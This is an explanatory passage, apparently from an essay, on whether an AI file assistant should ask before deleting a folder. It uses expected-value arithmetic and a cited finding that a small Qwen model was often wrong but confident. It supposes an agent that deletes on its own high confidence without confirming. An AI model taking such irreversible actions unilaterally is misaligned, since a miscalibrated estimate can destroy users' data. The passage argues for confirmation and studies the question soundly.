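A risk-neutral planner with a correct model would do much of this without explicit instructions, but it would act differently when it was very confident. At 99.5% confidence, the file assistant would delete the folder, because deleting yields 9.45 on average, despite a one in 200 chance of losing 100, while asking first always yields 9. An agent that always confirms before deleting accepts a slightly lower average in exchange for much less variance, which a risk-neutral planner would never do.

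The rule can still raise the average if the agent's confidence is unreliable. Suppose that in some cases where the agent is 99.5% sure, the true probability is only 95%. Deleting is then worth 4.5, so asking gains 4.5 in those cases and loses 0.45 in the others. Always asking is better if more than about one in 11 of these confident judgments is overconfident to this degree. Before training, the small Qwen model in Dai and colleagues' study was wrong and relatively confident in 53% of its conversations. For a model like that, following a fixed rule to confirm before deleting is probably safer than relying on its own estimate of whether a question is worthwhile.
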